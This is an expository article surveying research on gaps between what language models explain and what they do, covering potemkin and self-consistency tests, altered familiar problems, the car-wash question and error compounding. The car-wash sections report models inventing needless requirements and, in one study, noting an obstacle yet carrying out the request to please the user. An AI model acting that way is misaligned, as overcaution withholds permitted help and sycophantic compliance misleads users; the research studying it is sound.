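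The study also can't show whether defining a concept correctly makes a model more likely to use it correctly. Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, too few for a useful comparison. The separate-mechanisms account predicts that the ability to explain a concept and the ability to use it will vary independently, but testing this requires models that differ in how well they explain, and nearly all of these explained well.

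As in Zhang's test with decimals, the models defined the concepts and used them in separate queries. When GPT-4o chose the word "soft", its input didn't include its definition of ABAB. This separation is useful because a definition in another conversation can't influence the model's answer. But it also means that a potemkin rate doesn't measure how often a model contradicts itself within one answer.

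A researcher could bring the test closer to that case by pasting the model's own definition above each question. If the mistakes then disappeared, the model could apply the rule but had failed to recall it when answering. If they continued, failing to recall the rule wouldn't explain them, and the execution and separate-mechanisms accounts would both become more plausible.

### When models disagree with their own examples

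A model with a mistaken but consistent idea of a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) would write bad examples and then approve of them, while a model with no stable idea might reject its own examples. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it fitted the concept. They doubled the share of mismatches to get an incoherence score, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than guessing.

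GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning its answers contradicted each other about 32% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 overall and 1.04 on game theory, which is slightly worse than chance. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03, or about five mismatches in 320 examples.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had low incoherence scores (0.09 and 0.13) without a long chain of thought, so a low score doesn't depend on having one. A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. Qwen2-VL had the highest potemkin rates in classification and generation, yet its incoherence score was only 0.13. It may have been consistently wrong about some concepts. It may also have written simple textbook examples, which would be easy to recognise again whether or not it could handle harder ones.

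These scores give the commitment account little support, because a mismatch shows only that the model gave two incompatible answers. The error may be in the example, as with "soft", or in the later judgement.

### When models mark their own answers

The same ambiguity affects a second procedure, which Mancoridis and colleagues designed to work without human markers. When a model correctly answers a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers have it write five more questions on the same concept and answer them. They also have it write a version of each answer with a subtle error. Then they ask the model to mark all the answers as correct or incorrect. A potemkin is any case where the mark isn't the expected one, such as "incorrect" for an answer that the model had tried to get right. Including the answers with errors prevents a model from doing well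 by approving everything.

The overall rate was 0.62, which the researchers had doubled too, so the models gave an unexpected mark about 31% of the time. They call the rate a lower bound because the procedure misses cases where a model approves a wrong answer. They don't think it matters whether the answer or the mark was wrong, since a model that understood the concept would have got both right.

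It does matter for explaining the failure, as their own illustration shows. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a new question in which one person's father and another person's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It answered that the two people were third cousins, and later marked this answer as wrong. But the answer was right, so Claude's only mistake was in the marking. Grandchildren of two brothers are second cousins, and the children of second cousins are third cousins.

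The lower bound also depends on the model doing its other tasks properly. If the model tries to introduce an error into an answer but changes something harmless, it can reasonably mark the result "correct", but this still counts as a potemkin. The model was also instructed to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was correct, so a strict marker could reject a right conclusion because of a careless explanation. Some of the 31% may reflect such cases rather than misunderstood concepts.

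The most puzzling result is that o3-mini, which was very consistent about its own examples, had a potemkin rate of 0.66 here, while the far less consistent GPT-4o did better at 0.46. DeepSeek-R1 likewise had a lower incoherence score than DeepSeek-V3 but a higher potemkin rate, 0.50 against 0.38. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points this out and calls for an explanation.

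One possibility is that the tests differ in difficulty. A model can avoid incoherence by picking an easy example of a concept and recognising it later, but to avoid potemkins it has to solve new exam-style questions and detect small errors. Because each model writes its own questions and puts the errors into the answers itself, a more capable model might write harder questions, hide the errors better and so get a worse score. Nobody seems to have tested this, and until someone does, the procedure is a poor way to rank models. A fairer ranking would give every model the same questions and the same altered answers.

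### Two earlier comparisons from 2023

Researchers had tested models against themselves before 2025. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), Li and colleagues compared a model's answer to a question with its judgement of that answer. A model might say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then answer "no" when asked whether Canberra is the capital. The first task uses the model as a generator and the second uses it as a validator. Li and colleagues found that even the best models of the time often gave contradictory responses. The incoherence test applies the same method to examples of a concept instead of answers to questions.

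Li and colleagues also trained models to be more consistent. Across six tasks, the training worked, and it also made the models better at generating answers, judging them or both. The researchers hadn't supplied any correct answers, so the improvement probably came from information that the models already had but used only when generating or only when judging. This is evidence against the simplest retrieval account, in which a model that fails has no better information to use. The finding may not apply to explaining a rule and then using it, because neither generating nor judging required an explanation.

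*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues, proposed that a model's ability to generate impressive work may not depend on a comparable ability to understand it. By contrast, a person who can write a good sonnet can normally also answer questions about one. Experiments with language and images supported the hypothesis, though the results varied with the task.

The potemkin results are hard to compare with this hypothesis because the outcome depends on whether the error rate for recognising examples is doubled to correct for guessing. Before the correction, the models did better at recognising examples (27.5% wrong) than at generating them (40% wrong), the opposite of what the paradox predicts. After it, they did worse at recognising them (0.55 against 0.40), as the paradox predicts. The generation tasks also carried extra conditions, so neither comparison isolates the difference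 between recognising and generating.

### Similar tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the potemkin benchmark on models released in 2026, but several recent studies compare models' statements with their behavior.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) includes the human comparison that the potemkin study lacks. It uses ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers collected written rules from people and from o3, Claude and Gemini, and sorted them into rules that captured the intended idea, rules that were correct but relied on something unintended, and rules that were wrong. Of the 2,456 rules from people, 2,212 (about 90%) captured the intended idea, and the rest split evenly between the other two groups. So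 people don't always state the intended rule, even on puzzles that most of them solve in the expected way.

The study also supports the idea that models go wrong differently from people. People were more likely than models to describe the puzzles in terms of objects. Models, unlike people, used words for objects noticeably less often when they gave correct but unintended rules. Word choice is only indirect evidence of how someone understands a puzzle, but it bears directly on whether $\mathcal{F}_l$ and $\mathcal{F}_h$ differ, which the potemkin benchmark mostly assumes rather than measures.

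*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested whether two smaller OpenAI models could describe a good strategy and carry it out in Hotelling markets, where competing sellers choose their positions along a line. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but acted correctly in only 1 of 135 cases. The newer GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the prompt. Unlike the models in the potemkin benchmark, both usually failed at the description too, so most of their failures weren't cases of knowing a strategy and not using it.

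GPT-5-mini's best result also shows how an average can mislead. In one condition it described the strategy correctly in 25.9% of cases and acted correctly in 25.9%, which according to the paper closes the gap. But the paper's table lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition. Most likely, the table counts individual cases in which the description was right and the action wrong. If so, GPT-5-mini acted wrongly in more than half the cases it had described correctly. It would also have acted correctly in about as many cases that it had not described correctly, so the equal totals don't show that it was using its descriptions.

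*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent models in these studies. Each model had to work out the rules of an invented physical world, rewrite them in a form it could apply, and make predictions. Out of five attempts each at the four-stage test, Claude passed three, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini one.

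The models failed at different stages. All four of Gemini's failures came at the first stage, finding the rules, so they aren't cases of a correct explanation followed by an error. GPT-5.5 passed the first three stages every time and failed only at the last. Claude's two failures are closest to the leap-year reply, because it stated the rules correctly and then left one out or distorted it when it rewrote them. Five attempts are too few to say how often this error happens. But Claude still passed the two later stages both times, including the numerical predictions, so it used the rules successfully after writing them down wrongly.

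## Tests that change a familiar problem to detect recall

The retrieval account predicts that small changes to a familiar problem will cause errors even when the same method still solves it. Researchers have tested this by comparing a model's scores on well-known problems with its scores on altered versions of them.

A model's recall can be more or less specific. It may recall the answer itself, because of contamination. It may recall a procedure, such as "multiply, then subtract", and apply it to whatever numbers the problem contains. Or it may respond to a surface cue, a word or number that usually goes with a certain response. For example, "how many are left" usually goes with subtraction. Recalled procedures are the hardest to detect, because they give right answers as long as the problems keep the expected form.

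### One problem changed three ways

In an invented grade-school problem, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left? Six times 12 is 72, and taking away 50 leaves 22. The table shows three changes to this problem and, for each, a wrong answer that would be especially informative.

| Change | Right answer | Informative wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 trays of 13 rolls, 58 sold | 33 | 22 |
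| Added: "Eight of the rolls left are smaller than the rest." | 22 | 14 |
| Added: "The bakery gives away one roll with every ten it sells." | 17 | 22 |

If a model answers 22 after the numbers change, it is repeating the old answer. If it answers 33, it is not repeating the old answer, but it may still be following a template for problems of this type. The sentence about smaller rolls tests for a crude template. An answer of 14 suggests that the model subtracted 8 because the number was there and it associated "smaller" with subtraction.

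In the last version the baker sells 50 rolls and gives away five. A model that answers 22 has used the familiar procedure and left out the new rule. If it has just written that the baker gave away five rolls, it has made the same kind of mistake as in the leap-year reply. An answer of 18 probably means the model applied the rule but made an arithmetic error, which fits the execution account better.

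But the last version also has an extra step, so some models would do worse on it even if none of them relied on recall. The main weakness of such tests is that added difficulty can also lower scores, so the best designs make a problem less familiar without making it harder.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 tasks, each in a standard version and a version with altered rules. In the altered versions, the models added numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine and 5 + 5 is written 11. They worked with a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models usually did better than chance under the altered rules, but consistently worse than under the standard ones.

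A model might do worse because it ignored or misunderstood the altered rule. To check, the researchers also asked easy questions about each rule, such as which number follows another in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly and still did worse at the task. This resembles the leap-year reply, although for most tasks the researchers asked the easy question in a separate query.

The altered versions might also just be harder. Wu, Qiu and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 are longer on average. But difficulty doesn't explain why every model did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though base 16 needs six extra digits and bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are, however, more common in text because programmers use them.

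Familiarity therefore helped, though perhaps not because the models had memorised the sums. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which the researchers call an effect of memorisation. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 seems unlikely to have memorised most of their sums. A well-practised procedure for base 10 would produce the same result. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, partly because the models that did best under the standard rules also tended to do best under the altered ones.

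They hypothesize that people could adapt to most of these changes if they had enough time. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Common tasks and likely answers

The clearest comparison between equally hard tasks uses a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 the size of the shift, showed it an example and had it decode sentences. GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two.

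For anyone who decodes the cipher by counting letters, a shift of two is no harder than a shift of three. But GPT-4 reached 50% only on shifts of one, three and 13. A shift of one is the natural first example in an explanation of ciphers, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and people use a shift of 13 to hide text on online message boards. GPT-4 seems to have learned these three ciphers separately, without a general method for the other 22.

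The same thing happened in arithmetic. In one example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which has no particular use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. GPT-4 also did better at Pig Latin, which moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay", than at "Boar Etruscan", a variant the researchers invented that adds "-uv" instead. It converted 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan.

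McCoy and colleagues also kept the task the same and changed how likely the answer was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences, but only 13% of those that were jumbled words. The way text is split into tokens doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the single-token words in a separate test and the researchers matched the token lengths of the words they swapped in.

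This second result supports the retrieval account less clearly than the first. As McCoy and colleagues point out, a model that is uncertain about the right output tends to produce likely text. So a model could apply a method imprecisely and fill the gaps with plausible words. Such errors are easy to miss because they read well. In one case the hidden message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

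The same researchers repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024). It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still did better when the task was common or the answer was likely, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

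### New school problems and altered ones

Many developers have used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to measure mathematical ability. Because the problems are public, a high score could reflect contamination. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They commissioned a new set, GSM1k, and matched it to GSM8K for difficulty, including how often people solved the problems. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to drop more. Recalled answers therefore probably inflated some scores, but they don't explain why the leading models did well.

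New problems can't show whether a model depends on a template, because they have the same form as the old ones. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. In another test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, like the smaller rolls above. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, notes that adding one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

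The effects of changing only the names and numbers were much smaller, and chance could account for a good part of them. Suppose that a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.9. On a set of 100 independent questions, its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}}=0.03$$

or three percentage points. Scores anywhere from 84% to 96% would therefore be unremarkable, so the fact that a model's score varies from one set to another doesn't show that its reasoning is fragile. The original 100 questions are just one such set, so a model may also have scored a few points higher on them by luck. And if the new numbers are larger than the old ones, the arithmetic is harder.

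A drop of 65% is too large to be chance, but recall isn't the only possible explanation. School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a model may reasonably treat the extra clause as relevant, as a person might in an exam.

Golsefid built 4,473 new tests from the same 100 problems and gave them to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini. The stronger models handled rewording, spelling mistakes and layout changes well. All four did badly when a problem assumed something impossible, usually calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They were much better at detecting that a problem left out essential information. None of these models is from 2026, but the results suggest that changing the wording, spelling or layout of a school problem no longer reveals much about the stronger models.

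### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also look for recall by starting from the training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated how much individual documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Their method approximates how a model's answer would change if a document had counted for more or less in training. They applied it to 2.5 billion tokens sampled from the training text and compared the results for factual questions and simple mathematical ones.

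For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and the model relied on a largely different set of documents for each question. For mathematical questions, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. Many showed how to solve that kind of problem, such as with a formula or code, and the same document tended to influence the answers to many questions of one type.

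This is good evidence that the models had learned procedures and weren't just repeating answers. The sample covered only a small part of the training data, so the mathematical answers could be in documents that the researchers didn't examine. But the same sample contained many of the factual answers, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

The finding counts against the simplest retrieval account, but it doesn't show how general the learned procedures are. GPT-4's results with ciphers suggest that a procedure can be very narrow, working for a shift of three but not for a shift of two. A model with such narrow procedures could explain the general rule correctly and still apply it correctly only in familiar cases.

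### Problems that have no answer

The baker's problem becomes impossible if he has 72 rolls, bakes no more, and sells 80. A model that only multiplies and subtracts will get −8, or drop the minus sign and report 8. To answer well, it has to detect that the procedure doesn't apply.

Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, collected 363 faulty mathematics problems and tested whether ten models detected the faults without being warned. Gemini 1.5 Pro detected the most, at 33.3%, and GPT-4 detected 31.4%. Two models trained specially in mathematics detected only 10.2% and 5.0%, as one might expect if such training teaches a model to produce a solution to any problem it is given.

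In one problem, eight pounds of feathers and two ounces of gold cost $932, and fourteen pounds of feathers and three ounces of gold also cost $932. GPT-4-Turbo answered that five pounds of feathers and five ounces of gold would cost $5,825. It carried out the standard algebra correctly, but the answer requires feathers to cost minus $233 a pound, so the situation can't exist.

The low scores come partly from how the researchers chose the problems. They had GPT-4 rewrite 2,000 ordinary problems to make them unsolvable, then kept only those where GPT-4 reported that it had missed the fault when it first tried to solve them. The scores therefore don't measure how often GPT-4 overlooks faults in general.

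With a hint that the problem might be faulty, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose to 95.9% and GPT-4's to 63.4%. This suggests that the models could often find the fault once they had a reason to look for it. But every problem in the set was faulty, so a model that responded to the hint by rejecting every problem would have scored 100%. A fairer test would also include sound problems with the same hint.

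### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kevin posted a question that needs no mathematics: if he wants to wash his car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should he walk or drive? According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), he tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. The correct answer is to drive, because the car needs to be at the car wash.

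In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked the models the car wash question for Opper, a company that sells tools for using them. On a single try, 42 wrongly said to walk. Over ten tries each, five models were always right, 33 were never right, and 15 were right some of the time, including GPT-5, which was right seven times.

One wrong answer resembles the failure in the leap-year reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense only if the car had to go through the car wash anyway, and then chose walking. It mentioned the decisive fact but treated it as an exception. Perplexity's Sonar models correctly recommended driving, but their reasoning was just as odd. They argued that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution. On ten further tries, one of these models gave the same argument every time but recommended walking.

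People get this question wrong too. A survey company gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving, the correct answer. Some of those who chose walking may have clicked without thinking, and the survey didn't ask for reasons. Even so, an examiner can't treat "walk" as a mistake that only a machine would make.

Letting a model reason first often helps, but not always. Christopher Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tried a similar question on chatbots in May 2026. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with reasoning switched off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. In April, DeepSeek R1 had reached the right answer in its reasoning, then classified the question as a riddle and changed its answer to "walk". Horrocks ran each test once, so some of these results may be due to chance. He also warns that the question had become famous by then, and that newer models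 may have learned the answer from their developers or training data.

### How much the distance outweighs the goal

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured what drives the wrong answer in seven models whose weights are public. For a question $x$, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers:

$$s(x)=\log p(\text{WALK}\mid x)-\log p(\text{DRIVE}\mid x)$$

A positive score means the model prefers walking. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, and GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six.

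The researchers then replaced either the distance or the goal and measured how much $s$ changed. Changing the distance to 100 km moved the score 4 to 38 times as much as changing the goal to buying a coffee, depending on the model. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 19. The first comparison is lopsided because 100 km is an extreme distance, so the researchers treat the ratios only as a rough ranking and give no single figure for how far the distance outweighs the goal.

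In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, the researchers varied the distance from 10 m to 100 km, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short way makes sense. The preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way in both cases. Qwen3-32B, for example, began to prefer driving at 2 km for the car wash and at 5 km for the coffee shop. So needing the car at the car wash shifted the model somewhat toward driving, but it should have chosen driving at every distance.

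This is what we would expect if a surface cue competes with other information. However, the researchers read off the probabilities without letting the models write anything first, so the experiment shows only which answer the models lean towards. A chain of thought might correct that answer.

*BrainBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a set of 100 brainteasers. On questions with an unstated physical requirement, models averaged 40% correct. The paper suggests that models know a car must be present to be washed but fail to use this knowledge in context. That is plausible, but a low score alone doesn't show whether they failed to use the knowledge or lacked it.

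### Scoring both versions of a question

A model can also answer "drive" without taking the purpose of the trip into account, as the Sonar models did. To detect this, *The Model Says Walk* pairs each question with a nearly identical one in which the requirement no longer applies. For instance, someone who only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash can walk there. If a model recommends driving in both cases, its answer to the first isn't evidence that it accounted for the need to bring the car.

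The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, and human raters confirmed which answer was right for each question. Let $p_A$ be the rate at which a model chooses the more demanding option when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ the rate when it doesn't. The score is the difference:

$$S=p_A-p_R$$

A model that always recommends driving gets a score of $1-1=0$. The comparison also partly controls for added difficulty, because the two questions differ by only a few words and require the same kind of decision.

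The test covered ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They respected most kinds of requirement in 92% to 100% of the cases where one applied, but the rate was only 73% when an object had to be present, as at the car wash. When someone wanted new tyres fitted on a car across the street, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average. They also chose the more demanding option in roughly 19% to 28% of cases where nothing required it. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted this excess caution as success.

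Stating the requirement in the question helped the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout improved by 16 percentage points more than it did when the researchers added an irrelevant clause of the same length. Such models therefore failed partly because they didn't consider the requirement without a prompt. General advice helped much less. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal, its answers were as good as before on questions with a requirement, but it invented more requirements on questions without one. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the main resource was missing made it overcautious in a further 31% of cases.

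### Noticing the obstacle and carrying on

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, that included many irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, are the newest models in these studies. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the obstacle and declined to produce a plan in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. The researchers had selected requests that made a model fail, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use.

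Models often pointed out the obstacle and then carried out the request anyway. GPT-5.5 did this in 21.7% of all cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.5% and GLM-5.1 in 44.0%. The paper also reports that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising an obstacle, but that figure excludes answers in which it recognised the obstacle and refused. With those included, the figure is about 60%.

Missing knowledge doesn't easily explain these answers, because the model has just written the relevant fact. The answers also don't involve long calculations. They fit the separate-mechanisms account, but Wu, Xue and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that the model goes along with the user. Post-training rewards answers that people like, and a plan may look more helpful than a refusal.

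For four of the models, the researchers returned to such cases and asked about the underlying fact without the original request. The models answered more than 90% of these questions correctly, and the paper concludes that the failures come from suppressed rather than absent knowledge. But the follow-up covered only cases in which a model had already noticed the obstacle, so the model was likely to know the fact. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the request without mentioning any obstacle in a larger group of cases, 31.1% of its answers. Asking the same questions about those cases would show whether the model lacked the fact or had failed to use it.

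Simple instructions to check whether a request was feasible also substantially raised scores in the two models that the researchers tried. All 1,145 requests were impossible, so a model that rejected more requests of any kind would have improved just as much. Although the gains look more encouraging than the results from paired questions, possible requests with the same irrelevant numbers would be needed to show whether the models had become better at judging feasibility.

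## Why a known method fails over many steps

Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to choose two numbers between 1381 and 1453 and multiply them, so that it couldn't use a memorised answer. GPT-4 chose 1405 and 1421 and gave the product as 1,996,025. The correct product is 1,996,505.

The execution account can explain this even if GPT-4 knew how to multiply. The model may have had too little computation to work out the digits it wrote, or it may have made an error in one of many small steps. Researchers test these possibilities in different ways.

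### Computation per token

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and the model runs the text through them once to produce each token, however hard the question is. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel. But when each step needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in one pass. Writing the steps out gets around this limit, because each new token brings another pass that can use the results already written.

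Arkoudas's multiplication splits into four partial products:

$$
\begin{aligned}
1405\times 1000 &= 1{,}405{,}000\\
1405\times 400 &= 562{,}000\\
1405\times 20 &= 28{,}100\\
1405\times 1 &= 1{,}405
\end{aligned}
$$

A model that writes these lines can add them one at a time, reaching 1,967,000, 1,995,100 and finally 1,996,505. GPT-4 wrote none of the lines, so it had to compute the product in the few passes that produced its digits. It also had to write the leading digits first, although the school method starts with the last digit and carries to the left.

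GPT-4 got the first four digits and the last one right, but the hundreds and tens wrong. The last digit needs only 5 × 1, and a close estimate of the product gives the first few. But the hundreds digit depends on three products (4 × 1, 0 × 2 and 5 × 4) and a carry from the tens. A model that ran short of computation would be expected to make errors in the middle digits, though a single answer is weak evidence that this happened.

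*Think Fast* (2026) measured how much frontier models can do without a chain of thought. In one test, the model had to follow information through a series of links, and the best models could reliably follow five or six. Working out whether 2100 is a leap year takes fewer steps, so if a recent model wrote the leap-year reply, a shortage of computation is a poor explanation for it.

The same paper reports results from repeating the question in the prompt, which adds no information but gives the model more tokens to compute over. On one benchmark, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score of about 55 by 20 to 28 points, depending on the number of repeats. On another, it lowered the score by 16 to 19 points. Models can apparently use the extra computation even without new information, but they don't always benefit from it.

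### What tokens hide

Before text reaches the model's first layer, software cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with a number. The number for "berry" stands for the whole string and doesn't show that it contains two r's. A model can still learn how tokens are spelled from its training text, and GPT-4 spelled almost every word correctly when McCoy and colleagues tested it. But the model has to recall the spelling before it can count the letters. If it answers at once, it has to do both in a single pass through its layers.

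Repeated symbols are probably harder, because training text often spells out words but rarely states how many tildes are in a row. If a vocabulary had separate tokens for one, two, four and eight tildes, a row of 27 could reach the model as three eights, a two and a one, and the model would have to recall the length of each token and add the lengths. Arkoudas wrote his 27 negation signs in five blocks of five and a final pair, so a person could count 25 and add 2. GPT-4 gave its count of 28 in its first sentence, before writing any steps.

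Digits can also share a token. If the software uses a common scheme that groups them in threes from the left, the correct product becomes 199, 650 and 5, and GPT-4's becomes 199, 602 and 5. Only the middle token is wrong, but it covers three columns of the multiplication.

Tokens don't explain every miscount, because GPT-4 can also miscount things that aren't hidden inside tokens. Arkoudas greeted GPT-4 five times in separate messages, told it that three of the greetings were from his girlfriend, and asked how many times he had greeted it himself. GPT-4 answered four instead of two. It then explained that it was assuming there were seven greetings, but listed only five. Since seven minus three is four, GPT-4 may have written "four" first and then given a total that fit it.

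### How small errors compound

Even when each step is easy, a long task offers many chances to slip. Suppose that a model makes an error at each step with probability $e$, that the errors are independent, and that it never corrects one. The chance of getting $n$ steps right is then the chance of getting one right, multiplied by itself $n$ times:

$$P(\text{no errors in } n \text{ steps})=(1-e)^n$$

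With a 1% error rate at each step, all 100 steps succeed about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% at a 0.1% error rate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a March 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find the number of steps $H$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

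A model that gets 1% of steps wrong has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. If it gets 0.1% wrong, it has the same chance of completing about 693. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore makes much longer tasks possible.

The formula overestimates how often ordinary answers fail, partly because errors cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine problems out of ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1%, yet about 90% of its 100-step answers will be flawless, compared with the 37% that the formula gives. Many token choices are also harmless, since a proof can continue with "so", "hence" or "therefore". And a model can correct itself. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, a 1% error rate does about as much damage as a 0.1% rate.

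The formula fits best when the steps are similar, every step matters and the model doesn't revise earlier steps. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri and colleagues, was an influential early study of tasks that come close to meeting these conditions. One task was to choose numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum without taking two neighbours. For the list 4, 9, 6, 1, 8, the best choice is 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 18, while starting with the 9 gives at most 17. Dziri and colleagues found that accuracy fell as problems needed more steps in sequence, even when models could do each step. They favoured the version of the retrieval account in which a model joins remembered fragments.

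*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) returned to this task. The models could easily state the algorithm themselves, but the prompt outlined it in detail to rule out a failure to find the method. Accuracy still fell on longer lists, following the curve that the paper derives from small random errors building up. Compounding is therefore a plausible explanation for the decline, though it doesn't explain why a model gets an individual step wrong.

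### Carrying out a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires only execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 35 and "chair" is −12, the total goes from 0 to 35 and then to 23. The model doesn't have to recall the numbers or plan the steps, because the dictionary lists the numbers and the user chooses each word. The researchers used short words and small numbers to limit tokenization problems.

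Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families did the task without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns more than half the time. By the compounding formula, that means an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up words or only had to add pairs of numbers, so the difficulty came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

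Lack of a method can't explain these failures, because every turn requires the same operation and the models could already do it on the first turn.

The error rate also rose as the conversation went on. This could be because the conversation was longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue a history of mistakes with more mistakes.

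Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a flawless run, since it begins only after the first mistake. It matters when a task can tolerate one mistake but not several. It also makes the execution and commitment accounts harder to separate, because the model's earlier text becomes a cause of its later mistakes.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For a model without thinking, deleting older turns from the input also helped, though this works only when the remaining steps don't depend on them.

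In another experiment, the researchers named many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected them, it would have made about one error in 10,000 steps.

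The order of the computation seems to matter as well as the amount. Having Gemma3 12B answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer helped only a little, even though it used about as many tokens as a chain of thought. Separate attempts can't build on each other the way steps in a chain of thought can.

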